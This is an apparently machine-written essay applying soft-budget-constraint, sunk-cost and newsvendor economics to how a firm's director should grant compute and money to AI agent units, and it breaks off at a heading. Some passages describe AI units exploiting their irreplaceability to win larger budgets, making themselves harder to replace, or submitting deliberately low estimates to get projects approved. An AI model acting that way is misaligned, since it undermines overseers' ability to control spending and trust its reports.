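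The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a director spending her owners' money. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the fall during sessions, since people who approve prompts quickly are probably more likely to reach the fiftieth. Still, at three minutes a request, the director would reach her fiftieth after two and a half hours, with 450 left for the week.

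The reply that most requests are sound is weaker for budgets than for permissions. A command that would destroy a database is dangerous whatever else the user approves that day. But whether a request for 26 GPU-hours is four hours too large depends on what those hours are worth elsewhere, and the request doesn't include that information. For the same reason, the 13.6% is little evidence of how often the director would spot four hours too many. She could find out by having a few requests that she ought to refuse mixed in with the real ones.

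The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that people may judge a whole better than its parts. But users may also reject plans because they want changes, which are easy to request before work starts, or because Claude's plans are wrong more often than its commands. Anthropic doesn't report whether the rejections were justified.

If the inference is right, the director should spend her time on one plan for the week's compute instead of 500 requests. She would need to see alternatives, such as a budget of 11,000 hours and the extra delay it would cause, because a plan that listed only 13,000 hours and the reasons for them would be as easy to approve as the requests.

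## Units the approver cannot afford to refuse

Suppose the director now reads one plan a week instead of 500 requests, knows what an hour is worth elsewhere, and has time to study any unit's logs. She can also enforce her decisions. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets, compared three programs that cap an agent's spending, two of its own and one from a separate project. In a test that forced an agent to retry a task over several steps, none of them let it exceed its cap.

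Refusing is therefore technically easy, but the director can also raise the cap, and she may have good reason to if a unit reaches it halfway through work the firm needs.

### Firms that expect a rescue

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied this problem in state-owned firms in *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems* (1979) and *Economics of Shortage* (1980). A socialist firm that lost money seldom closed, because the state covered the loss with a subsidy, a tax concession or a loan that nobody expected the firm to repay. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, a spending limit that the spender expects the authorities to relax if it is exceeded. A firm with a hard budget constraint has to cut its spending or go bankrupt.

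A manager who expects a rescue has little reason to save on inputs. If steel becomes more expensive, he buys it anyway, and the state pays. Firms' demand for steel, labour and machines then keeps growing until there is no more to buy. Once shortages are common, a manager who might not find steel next month buys whatever he can today and stores it. That leaves less for other firms and gives them the same reason to stockpile. Kornai observed that socialist firms tended to pile up inputs, whereas firms in market economies tended to accumulate unsold goods.

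Economists disagree about how much of the shortage came from soft budgets. Socialist states also fixed many prices too low, which causes queues even when every buyer has a hard budget. In Kornai's account, higher prices alone would not have ended the shortage, because firms would have kept buying. The example firm's $5 charge would fail in the same way if units expected the director to cover their overspending.

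*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) extended the idea to any organization with a budget and a supporter, such as a government or a bank, that may cover its deficit. The organization has to expect rescue and behave differently because of it, so a single rescue isn't enough. The survey lists several motives for supporters, including recovering money they have already invested, saving jobs, protecting other firms that depend on the failing one, and avoiding embarrassment. An AI unit that is stopped doesn't lose a job the way steelworkers do when their plant closes, so the political pressure to save jobs mostly disappears. The money already invested and the dependence of others still give the approver reasons to keep the unit running.

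Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, measured how expecting a rescue affected borrowing by Swedish local governments. The central government made 1,408 discretionary transfers to them between 1979 and 1992. Pettersson-Lidbom estimated that a local government increased its debt by more than 20% on average when it went from a hard constraint to a soft one. Other estimates for Swedish local governments are lower, at 6% to 10%. All of these estimates depend on inferring what local politicians expected, but in all of them, expecting a rescue leads to more borrowing.

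The result may not carry over to every AI unit, because the politicians knew about earlier transfers and could plan around them. Agents that ignore their budgets, like Ramp's coding agents, would presumably spend the same under a hard constraint as under a soft one until they reached the hard limit.

### Saying yes with all the facts

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, explained why a lender who cares only about money may continue to finance a project after learning that it is bad. Suppose one of the example firm's AI managers proposes to have its units rewrite the billing software for $10,000, and the director agrees. The money runs out before the software works. The half-finished software is worth nothing, but another $10,000 would finish it, and it would then be worth $15,000 to the firm.

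| | Director refuses the second $10,000 | Director grants it |
|---|---|---|
| Spent before the decision | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Spent after the decision | $0 | $10,000 |
| Value of the software | $0 | $15,000 |
| Gain from the decision itself | $0 | $5,000 |
| Result for the whole project | −$10,000 | −$5,000 |

The director should grant the money. She knows that the project will lose $5,000 overall and that she would never have started it if she had known its true cost, but refusing now would double the loss. This decision doesn't require any irrational attachment to the first $10,000, and it would be just as sensible if someone else had paid that instalment.

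She may also be right to start such projects, since she can't recognize them at the beginning. Suppose each of the ten managers proposes one project a quarter. Six are good, and each costs $10,000 and returns $14,000 with no second instalment. Four are poor, like the billing software. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that proposers know which kind of project they have, but the lender doesn't. If managers are scored on completed projects, they have a reason to propose the poor ones too, as long as they expect the second instalment.

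| What the director does | Projects proposed | Total spending | Firm's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants every second instalment | 6 good, 4 poor | $140,000 | +$4,000 |
| Refuses them, to the managers' surprise | 6 good, 4 poor | $100,000 | −$16,000 |
| Refuses them, as the managers expected | 6 good | $60,000 | +$24,000 |

If the director approves every request for a second instalment, the firm spends $140,000. If she had known at the start which projects were good, it would have spent $60,000. She has still made no mistake, because funding all ten projects earns the firm $4,000, which is better than funding none, and each second instalment leaves the firm $5,000 better off than refusing it would. Funding the whole group remains worthwhile until poor projects make up about 44% of it.

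She would do best if the managers believed she would refuse. But once a poor project has started, refusing costs her $5,000, and the managers can work that out. Economists call this a commitment problem, because she would gain from committing in advance to refuse but has no reason to follow through once the project is under way.

### Ways to make a refusal believable

The approver could refuse anyway and build a reputation for it. Refusing all four second instalments by surprise costs the firm $20,000 more than granting them. If the managers then stop proposing poor projects, the firm gains $20,000 every quarter afterwards and recovers the extra cost after one more quarter.

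AI units may not learn from past refusals. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which presents a framework for limiting what agents can consume, notes that agents built on language models are usually created for one task and then discarded, so sanctioning an individual agent is pointless. A unit created in April has no memory of what the director refused in January. The director can write her record of refusals into every unit's instructions, which is quicker than building a reputation among people. She could also have the software end a task automatically when it exceeds its limit, as Ye and Tan's framework does, although anyone with the authority to set the limit can usually change it.

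A believable refusal also helps only if the managers can tell good projects from poor ones. If they can't, they will propose all ten whatever she has promised. Refusing every second instalment then costs the firm $16,000 each quarter, and she would do better to keep granting them. There is serious doubt that AI managers can tell which projects are good, since the models in Ramp's experiment were poor at judging from unfinished work which tasks would succeed. Predicting success before work starts is probably no easier.

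Dewatripont and Maskin proposed dividing the money among several lenders. In their model, small lenders can't afford a project's second instalment, so a new lender has to pay it and will want much of the return. The first lender can increase the return by supervising the project closely, but it now has less to gain from doing so. It therefore supervises less, and the project returns less.

In the example firm, the director could give each AI manager a fixed pool and require any second instalment to come from another manager's pool. Suppose the billing software would be worth only $9,000 without the first manager's close attention. The second manager would then lose money by paying $10,000 to finish it, and so would refuse. The first manager, expecting this, has less reason to propose the project.

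Dividing the money this way relies on each manager caring about its own pool, so the director would have to make that part of how she scores them. It also discourages some good projects. Suppose a slower project needs both instalments but would be worth $24,000 with close supervision, a gain of $4,000. If weaker supervision cuts its value by the same proportion as it cut the billing software's, the project is worth only $14,400, and nobody should start it. Dewatripont and Maskin acknowledge this drawback, noting that decentralized lending puts too much weight on short-term returns.

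### What makes an AI unit hard to lose

Some units do the same work for years instead of working on a project that ends. The director may have to keep granting such a unit more than she would like because losing it would harm the firm. The firm could lose what the unit has accumulated, other units may depend on it, or the firm may no longer have people who could do the work instead.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, argues that stopping an agent differs from stopping an ordinary program. Operating systems treat the end of a program as an event of little consequence, but stopping an agent may discard learned strategies, knowledge of its context and unfinished plans. Foster concludes that existing systems offer no principled way to decide when an agent should stop or how to preserve what it has accumulated. The paper is about the design of computer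 systems and doesn't measure how much is lost, which probably varies a great deal. A unit that tests software from written instructions may lose almost nothing, while one that has handled the same suppliers for a year may have learned things that nobody else has recorded.

Dependence on a unit can spread without anyone deciding that it should. Foster points out, for example, that sub-agents that outlive their supervisor can each have their own goals and accumulated context. Suppose nine units in the example firm rely on a tenth for daily test results, and each loses 20 hours of work if the tenth stops for a day. The firm loses $20 for each hour of need a unit can't cover, so a one-day stoppage costs $3,600. The director would be right to grant up to 720 extra GPU-hours at $5 each to prevent it, more than five times the tenth unit's usual weekly request.

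The 720 hours measure the disruption from losing the unit suddenly and are a poor guide to the value of its work. With a month's notice, the director could train a replacement while the original kept working, and the nine would never stop. The unit's influence over the budget therefore comes mostly from the urgency.

Human skill disappears more slowly. If the firm's accountants leave after AI units take over the ledger, the director can no longer threaten to return the work to them, even if no unit made a request the day they left. Keeping one accountant on the ledger for a day a week might cost $400 a week, the price of 80 GPU-hours at $5 each. That is expensive if it only keeps one unit from requesting 20 GPU-hours too many, but reasonable if the whole ledger team is hard to replace.

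### How much excess the cost of replacement protects

Suppose a unit holds more hours than a newly designed unit would need for the same work, and the director can reduce its hours only by replacing it. Replacing it is worthwhile if doing so saves more over the rest of the task than it costs. At $5 an hour over 50 weeks, each excess hour a week costs $250.

| Cost of replacing the unit | Excess hours a week the director should tolerate, 50 weeks left | With 10 weeks left |
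|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4 | 20 |
| $5,000 | 20 | 100 |
| $25,000 | 100 | 500 |

If each of the hundred units cost $5,000 to replace, the director would be right to tolerate 20 excess hours a week from each. The total would be 2,000 hours a week, the same excess as in the original example, and it would last for a year with her full knowledge. If the tasks had only ten weeks left, she should tolerate even more.

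These figures are for a choice between keeping the unit as it is and replacing it. But she can usually grant 110 hours instead of 130, and the unit will carry on with a few more delays. Being hard to replace protects a unit's extra hours only if cutting them would stop the vital work, or if she can't tell which hours that work needs. She can study any unit's logs, so she should rarely be unable to tell here. A cut is more likely to stop vital work where a unit does one large job that fails completely without enough compute, such as closing the accounts on the last day of the month.

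Another answer to the approver objection is that the director could have prevented the dependence by requiring a replacement plan before she let nine units rely on the tenth, so the later grants result from her earlier carelessness. This is fair if she approved the dependence. But units can start using one another's results for convenience, without making a request that anyone has to approve. To prevent that, she would have to control which units may rely on which, as well as how many hours each one holds.

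### Copies, saved state and rival models

An AI unit can be copied quickly and the copy tested with fewer resources. That isn't possible with one of Kornai's firms, such as a steelworks, because the copy would need the workers and their knowledge too. Foster calls for ways to save an agent's accumulated state and move it between systems. If the director can do both, stopping a unit loses only the state accumulated since the last save.

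She can also test a cut before making it. She can run a copy of a unit for a week on 110 hours while the original runs on 130. At $5 an hour, the copy costs $550. If it does the work equally well, she can reduce the original's grant with little risk. The copy shouldn't have access to anything outside the test, or both might pay the same supplier. Foster asks which of two copies is the original and what that means for the commitments it has made. The firm should decide this before the test, since a customer with an agreement with one copy won't care which copy the director prefers.

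Saved state is useful only if it is complete. For instance, the shopkeeping agent that lost its staff handbook couldn't have passed it on to a successor that received only its working memory. Ye and Tan remark that agents usually last for one task, which suggests that this problem is limited for now. Foster's paper is about agents that persist and accumulate experience, so the two descriptions mostly apply to different agents. A firm can make its units easier to replace by choosing short-lived ones wherever the work allows.

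Competing models also make a unit easier to replace, because another company's model could take over the task from the same notes. The notes may need rewriting, and the new model may make different mistakes. But the supplier can be hard to replace even when each unit is easy to replace. If switching one unit costs $1,000, the director can easily do it. If all hundred units run on the same supplier's model and have to switch together, it costs $100,000. The supplier could then raise its prices by nearly $2,000 a week for 50 weeks before the firm would gain by leaving.

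### Occupying a strong position and exploiting it

A unit can be hard to replace without exploiting that position. The unit closing the accounts might ask for 130 hours because it expects to need them, and would ask for the same amount if ten replacements were ready. A unit exploits its position if it asks for more because the firm can't easily replace it, or if it deliberately makes itself harder to replace, for example by keeping poor records or encouraging other units to depend on it.

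The excess can be equally large whether the manager concealed the true cost or honestly misjudged it, because the director gains $5,000 from finishing the billing software either way. But the right response differs. A unit that exploits its position will ask for less if it believes she will refuse, so committing in advance to refuse works. A unit that isn't exploiting its position will make the same request anyway and stop work when she refuses, so refusing only causes the loss she wanted to avoid. She has to make that unit easier to replace instead.

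She could use copies to tell the two cases apart. One copy would receive the usual instructions, and the other would also be told that a replacement was ready. If the second copy asked for fewer hours, the original unit might have been exploiting its position. But the second copy might also have taken the added sentence as a hint to save money, so she would need a third copy that was told to save money but not told about a replacement. Even then, she would learn how the model responds to such messages, which isn't quite the same as learning what the original unit was doing.

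A unit can make itself harder to replace without trying to. For instance, it might keep its notes in a private shorthand to save tokens, which is reasonable on its own, but after a year no other unit can read them. The director could catch this by having a new unit work from the notes for one day each month, with the original ready to step back in. The work the new unit couldn't do would show her roughly what the organization would lose if she refused the original unit's requests.

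## Long projects approved one step at a time

The billing software needed one extra instalment, and the director was right to grant it because she couldn't commit in advance to refusing. Other projects go over budget several times. Suppose an AI manager proposes a tool that drafts replies to customers. It expects the work to cost $10,000, and the finished tool would be worth $15,000 to the firm. The director approves, but when the $10,000 is gone, the tool doesn't work and is worth nothing. The manager reports that another $5,000 will finish it, and the director approves that too. The same thing happens twice more, and the third extra $5,000 produces a working tool.

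| Request | Amount | Already spent | Gain from paying, if this payment finishes the tool | Result for the whole project in that case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10,000 | $0 | $5,000 | +$5,000 |
| First extra payment | $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Second extra payment | $5,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | −$5,000 |
| Third extra payment | $5,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | −$10,000 |

The firm has paid $25,000 for a tool worth $15,000. Each time the manager asked for another $5,000, the director compared it with the tool's $15,000 value. As with the billing software, she was right to leave out the money already spent. Each extra payment promised a gain of $10,000, twice that of the original project. Quinn's self-torturer knows that his device has a thousand settings, but the director never knew how many more payments she would be asked to make.

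Overruns also raise the amount of compute the firm holds. Suppose the $10,000 pays for 200 GPU-hours a week for ten weeks, at $5 an hour, but the project takes 25 weeks. If each of the ten managers starts one such project every ten weeks, the firm starts one a week. If projects finished on schedule, ten would be running at any time and would hold 2,000 GPU-hours a week. With the overruns, 25 are running and they hold 5,000, though no project ever holds more than 200. The extra 3,000 last as long as projects keep overrunning, and the director can recall them only by abandoning unfinished work.

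### What the overruns should teach the director

Comparing $5,000 with $15,000 makes sense only if the payment is sure to finish the tool. If the chance that it will is p, the payment is worth p × $15,000 on average, so she should approve it only when p is above one third.

Each failed forecast is evidence about p. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate for someone who starts with no idea how reliable the forecasts are. If s of the last n forecasts were right, the chance that the next one is right is

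(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The manager's original forecast of $10,000 counts as the first failure.

| Extra payment | Failed forecasts so far | Chance that this one is right | Average value of paying | Average gain after the $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/3 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Second | 2 | 1/4 | $3,750 | −$1,250 |
| Third | 3 | 1/5 | $3,000 | −$2,000 |

On these figures, approving and refusing are equally good the first time, and she should refuse after that. But if eight of the manager's ten forecasts on earlier projects were right, the rule gives a 60% chance of success for the third extra payment, and she should approve it. That estimate is probably too high, because one misunderstanding about the tool could have caused all three failures, and successes on other projects are weak evidence about whether it did.

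Refusing can still turn out badly. If she had refused the second extra payment, the firm would have lost $15,000 and had no tool, whereas it lost $10,000 by carrying on. Even perfect foresight would have helped her mainly at the start, because after the first $10,000, finishing the tool was going to cost exactly what it was worth.

The overruns are therefore most useful for judging the next proposal. If tools of this kind usually cost two and a half times the first estimate, she should treat a request for $10,000 as a request for $25,000 and approve it only if the result is worth more than that. To know the ratio, the firm has to keep every first estimate and compare it with the final cost. The right remedy also depends on why the estimates were low.

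### Honest forecasts that keep failing

Honest estimates that are correct on average can still lead to overruns on every project the firm approves. Suppose twenty projects would each cost $16,000 and be worth $15,000. The managers' estimates are $4,000 too low for half of them and $4,000 too high for the other half. The director approves the ten that seem to cost $12,000 and refuses the ten that seem to cost $20,000. By approving the projects that look cheap, she picks the underestimates, so all ten run over and she loses $1,000 on each.

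This explains a first overrun better than it explains a third one. Once a project is under way, an unbiased forecaster should sometimes finish it with less than the extra funding. Several overruns in a row suggest that the forecaster is repeating the same mistake.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents manage a simulated company's finances, describes a case like this. The model Qwen3.5-397B made an optimistic plan in the first month without checking the company's internal records. It then spent two years running forecasts that each reinforced the plan, and put off raising money until the cash was almost gone. GPT-5.4 failed differently. It checked the company's position only at the start and relied on that information for 27 months. The benchmark's designers chose both cases to illustrate failure, so they don't show how common such failures are.

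The director can check for this by giving a fresh unit the project's files and spending record, but not the manager's forecast, and asking it to estimate the remaining work. If the manager has repeated its first mistake, the fresh unit's estimate should be higher than the manager's.

### Attachment to money already spent

An approver may also keep approving resources for a project because of what she has already committed to it. Researchers call this escalation of commitment, and the classic experiment is in Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He had 240 business students play an executive at a company with falling earnings. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million for development, while others read that someone else had made the choice. They then learned that the chosen division had done well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between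 the two divisions. Students put far more into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested for the sunk cost effect outside a role-play. They sold season tickets at a university theatre to the first 60 people who asked, randomly charging them the full $15 or giving them a discount of $2 or $7. The price people had already paid should not have affected how often they went. Over the first five plays, the 18 full-price buyers in the final sample used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The groups were small, so this is modest evidence, but the buyers were making real choices.

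Their questionnaires gave larger effects. In one, the reader is president of an airline company that has spent $10 million on a plane that radar can't detect. The project is 90% complete when a rival starts selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the research money to finish. When the company had spent nothing on such a plane and an employee suggested using the last $1 million of its research money to build one, only 10 of 60 agreed.

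The two stories differ in more than past spending. In the first, a million dollars finishes a ten-million-dollar plane, while in the second it pays for an entire plane. Arkes and Blumer tried to correct for this by raising the cost in the second story to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students agreed. But those students had to spend the full amount to get their plane. No group could get a ten-million-dollar plane for $1 million without having already paid the other $9 million, so students given the first story may have been responding to how nearly finished the project was.

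Students also gave the nearly finished plane a higher chance of financial success than the plane nobody had started, 41% on average compared with 34%. An approver who tries to ignore past spending may therefore still rely on a forecast distorted by it. Past spending can also lead people to spend too little. Students were less willing to buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent printing press for $10,000 if they had just bought a new press themselves (43 of 81 agreed) than if they had just bought trucks (49 of 64). Arkes and Blumer concluded that people want to avoid appearing wasteful.

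Later studies give mixed support to Staw's own result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated his experiment with 365 Polish speakers. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, and whether they had made the first choice had no effect. The replication omitted one step, in which Staw's students briefly justified that choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used methods from experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the investment.

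*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of work on escalation, gives more support to the broader idea that money and time already spent encourage people to continue. But the effect may depend on the method used to study it. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people showed the effect in hypothetical stories and the opposite effect in their actual behaviour. The director shouldn't assume that attachment explains her approvals, especially since the arithmetic alone justified each one.

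The director may also have a social reason to continue. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three experiments, with 3,888 participants, in which people placed more trust in decision-makers who stuck with a failing course than in those who abandoned it. If the firm's owners feel the same way, a director who abandons projects could damage her standing with them even when she is right.

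### Whether AI managers escalate

An AI manager has no career to protect, but it was trained on text written by people who do. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini in 6,500 trials based on Staw's design.

Acting alone, the model did the opposite of Staw's students. After poor results, it gave the division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After good results, it gave $14.41 million and $14.19 million, respectively. In 500 trials as an adviser, it never supported an executive's plan to put more money into a failing division. The paper's overall "escalation" rate of 26% in this part also counts cases where the model backed moving money away, so it is a poor measure of escalation.

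The results changed when two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy had the final say and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were peers who decided jointly. If that is right, a firm that asks two AI managers to agree on each extra payment could do worse than a firm with one.

But the figures for this experiment don't fit together. The paper reports that one division received an average of 48.7% of the money across all 500 trials, but it also gives averages of 46.2% and 99.2% for the two halves, which would make the overall figure about 73%. Those two averages are identical to the escalation rates, so someone may have copied them into the wrong column. The paper's discussion also describes the model as rational in the first three experiments, including this one. The difference between peers and advisers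 needs independent replication before anyone designs a firm around it.

In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. His job was at risk, his stock options depended on the division, and he faced a divorce and a child's college fees. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues compared this only with an even split, not with the same decision without those pressures. The stock options also gave the character a selfish reason to favour the division, which is different from attachment to past spending. An AI manager in the example firm has nothing comparable, unless someone gives it an elaborate identity as the project's founder.

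The version of o4-mini they used dates from April 2025, and firms in late 2026 have much newer models. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. It varied the subject of the story, the label on the task and the personality the model had to adopt, with 160 responses for each combination. The effect was exactly zero in nine of the twelve combinations and under two percentage points in the others. The paper also cites a test of eight models that found negligible effects. By contrast, *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing with failing projects once the prompt mentioned past spending. The evidence on models acting alone leans towards little or no attachment to past spending, but the gpt-oss test doesn't show what happens when models discuss a decision with one another.

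A firm can test its own managers. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gives search agents an invented history of dead ends, varies its length, and compares how often they change strategy after that history and after a neutral one. The director could similarly give copies of a manager the same evidence about what a project still needs, but tell some that it has cost $20,000 so far and others that it has cost nothing.

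### Low first requests made to get started

A manager that expects the tool to cost $25,000 and knows the director will refuse that amount might ask for $10,000 now and the rest later. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who described this strategy in 1981. He said the trick was to get more plants under construction before opponents noticed, because by then the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" and nobody sensible would stop construction.

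Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies cost overruns on large construction projects, has written about both deliberately low estimates and honest optimism. Barkett and colleagues cite his 2009 article with Massimo Garbuio and Dan Lovallo, *Delusion and deception in large infrastructure projects*, on the Sydney Opera House. Better forecasting methods help with honest optimism but not with deception, since a promoter who sets an estimate low on purpose may already have a good forecast.

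Salespeople use a similar method called the low-ball technique. A dealer gets a customer to agree to buy a car at a discount, then withdraws the discount. The customer is more likely to buy than if the dealer had asked for the full price from the start. Arkes and Blumer distinguish this from the sunk-cost effect because the customer hasn't paid anything yet. So a low first request might influence the director even before the firm spends money on the project.

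AI managers could make low requests without planning to deceive the director. If the firm tries several sets of instructions for its managers and keeps those that get the most projects approved, it will keep instructions that produce low estimates, even if nobody wrote them for that purpose. The director can look for this pattern by asking a manager to estimate the cost of projects she has already decided to fund or refuse. If those estimates are regularly higher than the ones in its proposals, the manager's estimates depend on what it stands to gain.

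Penalizing managers for overruns would discourage low requests but encourage padding. A manager that expects to spend $10,000 would ask for $15,000, and large buffers would return. If the firm also penalized underspending, a manager with $5,000 left over could spend it to match its estimate. An estimate from a unit that won't do the work and gains nothing from its approval avoids both problems, although that unit will know less about the task.

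### The case for approving in stages

Approving everything at the start can be worse than the step-by-step approval that produced the $10,000 loss. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of working, costs $10,000 and is worth $15,000 if it works. Paying for all of it at once loses $2,500 on average. Now suppose the first $2,000 pays for a trial that shows whether the rest will work. The director spends the remaining $8,000 only if the trial succeeds, so she gains $1,500 on average. Approving the project in stages makes it worth starting because she can stop after a failed trial.

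The trial has to be able to fail, but if the manager both writes the progress report and decides what counts as progress, every stage may look successful. The director should choose the test before the work starts and set the point at which she will ask for a new estimate. For the reply tool, that might be when total spending reaches the tool's value of $15,000. Automatically stopping there would have cost the firm more than finishing did, but a new estimate might have shown whether the tool needed one more payment or five.

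It also helps if someone other than the person who approved the start decides whether to continue. This advice comes from Staw and Jerry Ross, and Dunegan found conditional support for it in a working organization instead of among students. A new approver can still be swayed by money already spent. When Arkes and Blumer described the radar-proof plane as another company's project, 37 of 58 students would still finish it, while only 2 of 37 would start one with nothing yet spent. The firm could tell the new approver how many forecasts have failed, and by what proportion, but leave out the total spent, because past failures are evidence about the next forecast and the total adds little except a reason to feel wasteful.

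An AI controller could check more often than a person. *Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (2026) studied controllers that read a record of an agent's work and judge whether it is making progress, needs more information, is stuck repeating a failing approach, or is very unlikely to finish within its remaining budget. These controllers raised the agents' costs without improving their success. A reviewer can also give up on a project too soon. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game that measures how long players keep pursuing goals they should abandon. People tend to persist too long, but a model called Centaur switched more often than the game required. A firm that replaced the director with such a model would pay to start many tools but finish few of them.

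Stopping is cheaper if each stage produces something usable. Suppose the first $10,000 had bought a tool that handled only the simplest messages and was worth $6,000. If the director had refused the first extra payment, the firm would have lost $4,000 instead of $10,000. Finishing would have added only $9,000 of value, so the director should have paid another $5,000 only if the chance of success was above 56%, compared with 33% when the unfinished tool was worth nothing.

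## Safety margins when every unit fears the same shortfall

A unit can guard against a low forecast by adding a buffer to its initial request, as the example firm's units do with their extra 30 hours. The right buffer size depends on what a shortage costs and whether the units can share a reserve.

### How large one unit's buffer should be

A newspaper seller has to order tomorrow's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Unsold copies are worthless, but running out loses sales. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, and its solution applies to GPU-hours too. Let b be the net cost of being one hour short and h the cost of holding one hour too many. An extra hour saves b if the unit turns out to need it and wastes h if it doesn't, so the unit should keep adding hours until

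probability that the request covers the need = b / (b + h).

In the example firm, an hour of uncovered need costs $20 in delay. If an hour is worth $5 elsewhere, being one hour short costs a net $15, because the firm gets $5 from the other use. An idle hour costs $5, so the ratio is 15/20, or 75%. On the bell curve, a request covers the need 75% of the time if it is about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the average, or 113 hours. If an hour is worth $2 elsewhere, the ratio is 90% and the request is 126 hours. Rounded to the nearest ten, these match the 110 and 130 hours found earlier.

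A 30-hour buffer is right when an hour is worth about $1.34 elsewhere. If idle hours cost the unit nothing, h is zero and the ratio is 100%, so the rule sets no limit on the buffer.

Language models don't reliably follow the rule. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) had three models play the newspaper seller for 15 rounds. In one version the ratio was 75%, as in the example firm at $5 an hour, and demand followed a bell curve averaging about 150. The best order was 184, but GPT-4 ordered 181 on average, GPT-4o 170 and LLaMA-8B 154. When the ratio was 25%, the best order was 117, but the models ordered between 154 and 176. They held too little when spare stock was cheap and too much when it was expensive. These biases persisted when the researchers put the formula in the instructions.

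In *SabreAgent* (2026), GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, all old models by now, managed stock over many periods. They scored between 0.46 and 0.49 overall, slightly better than the 0.44 of a standard stocking rule. Gemini scored 0.54 when it revised the rule's recommendation instead of choosing the order itself. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), a model wrote a stocking rule that orders more when future stock is more uncertain, much as the example firm's units do.

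### One reserve or a hundred

The newsvendor rule sets each unit's buffer as if the unit were alone. If units can lend each other hours, the firm needs a reserve only against unusually high total demand. In most weeks some units need more than 100 hours and others need less, and the differences partly cancel.

How far they cancel depends on the correlation between the units' needs, written ρ. It is 0 if one unit's need says nothing about another's, and 1 if all the needs rise and fall together. For n units, each with standard deviation σ, and the same correlation between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is

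σ × √(n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

If 100 units have independent needs, each with a standard deviation of 20 hours, the standard deviation of their total need is 20 × √100, or 200 hours. Each unit's own buffer is one and a half standard deviations, so a shared reserve set the same way is 300 hours. At a correlation of 0.3, the term in square brackets is 1 + 99 × 0.3, or 30.7, so the standard deviation of the total is 20 × √3,070, about 1,108 hours, and the reserve is about 1,660. At a correlation of 1, the standard deviation is 20 × √10,000, or 2,000 hours, and the reserve is 3,000.

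| Correlation between units' needs | Standard deviation of the total | Shared reserve | Separate buffers exceed it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 hours | 300 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 0.1 | 660 hours | 990 hours | 2,010 hours |
| 0.3 | 1,108 hours | 1,660 hours | 1,340 hours |
| 1 | 2,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 0 hours |

A shared reserve of 300 hours covers the firm's total need in 93 weeks out of 100, the same rate at which each separate buffer covers its own unit's need. With separate buffers, about seven units still run short in an average week, by a total of about 59 hours. If needs are independent, the shared reserve cuts the average weekly shortfall to about 6 hours with a tenth of the spare compute.

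In a standard result in inventory theory, Eppen showed that separate stocks cost more than a single stock, and that the saving depends on how correlated the demands are (*Effects of Centralization on Expected Costs in a Multi-Location Newsboy Problem*, 1979). If demands are identical and uncorrelated, the cost of a single stock grows only with the square root of the number of demands it serves, so serving a hundred costs ten times as much as serving one. *A Copula Approach to Inventory Pooling Problems with Newsvendor Products* (2012) cites a later study that found correlation can require significantly larger safety stocks.

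The firm could get most of the saving without a single pool for all units. If each AI manager kept a shared reserve for its own ten units, the ten reserves would total about 950 hours if the units' needs were independent and about 1,820 if their correlation were 0.3.

Sharing may also have a cost, for instance if the firm has to copy data or interrupt a job whenever an hour changes hands. For stocks in several places, Fafe and Goyal (2026), in *Multi-location Newsvendor*, derive a rule that lies between separate and shared reserves. When moving an hour always costs the same amount, ℓ, each unit's holding should satisfy

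α × (probability that it covers its own need) + (1 − α) × (probability that the total covers all needs) = b / (b + h),

where α is ℓ / (b + h). If moving is free, α is 0 and only the total matters. If it costs as much as b and h together, α is 1 and every unit should hold its own buffer.

Suppose needs are independent and an hour is worth $1.34 elsewhere, which makes 30 hours the right buffer for each unit if they don't share. If moving an hour between units costs $4, α is 0.2 and the units should hold about 860 spare hours in total. If it costs $10, they should hold about 2,220. Free sharing would require only 300, so a modest sharing cost can justify a total several times larger, and the director should know that cost before she calls separate buffers wasteful.

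### When the buffers are easiest to defend

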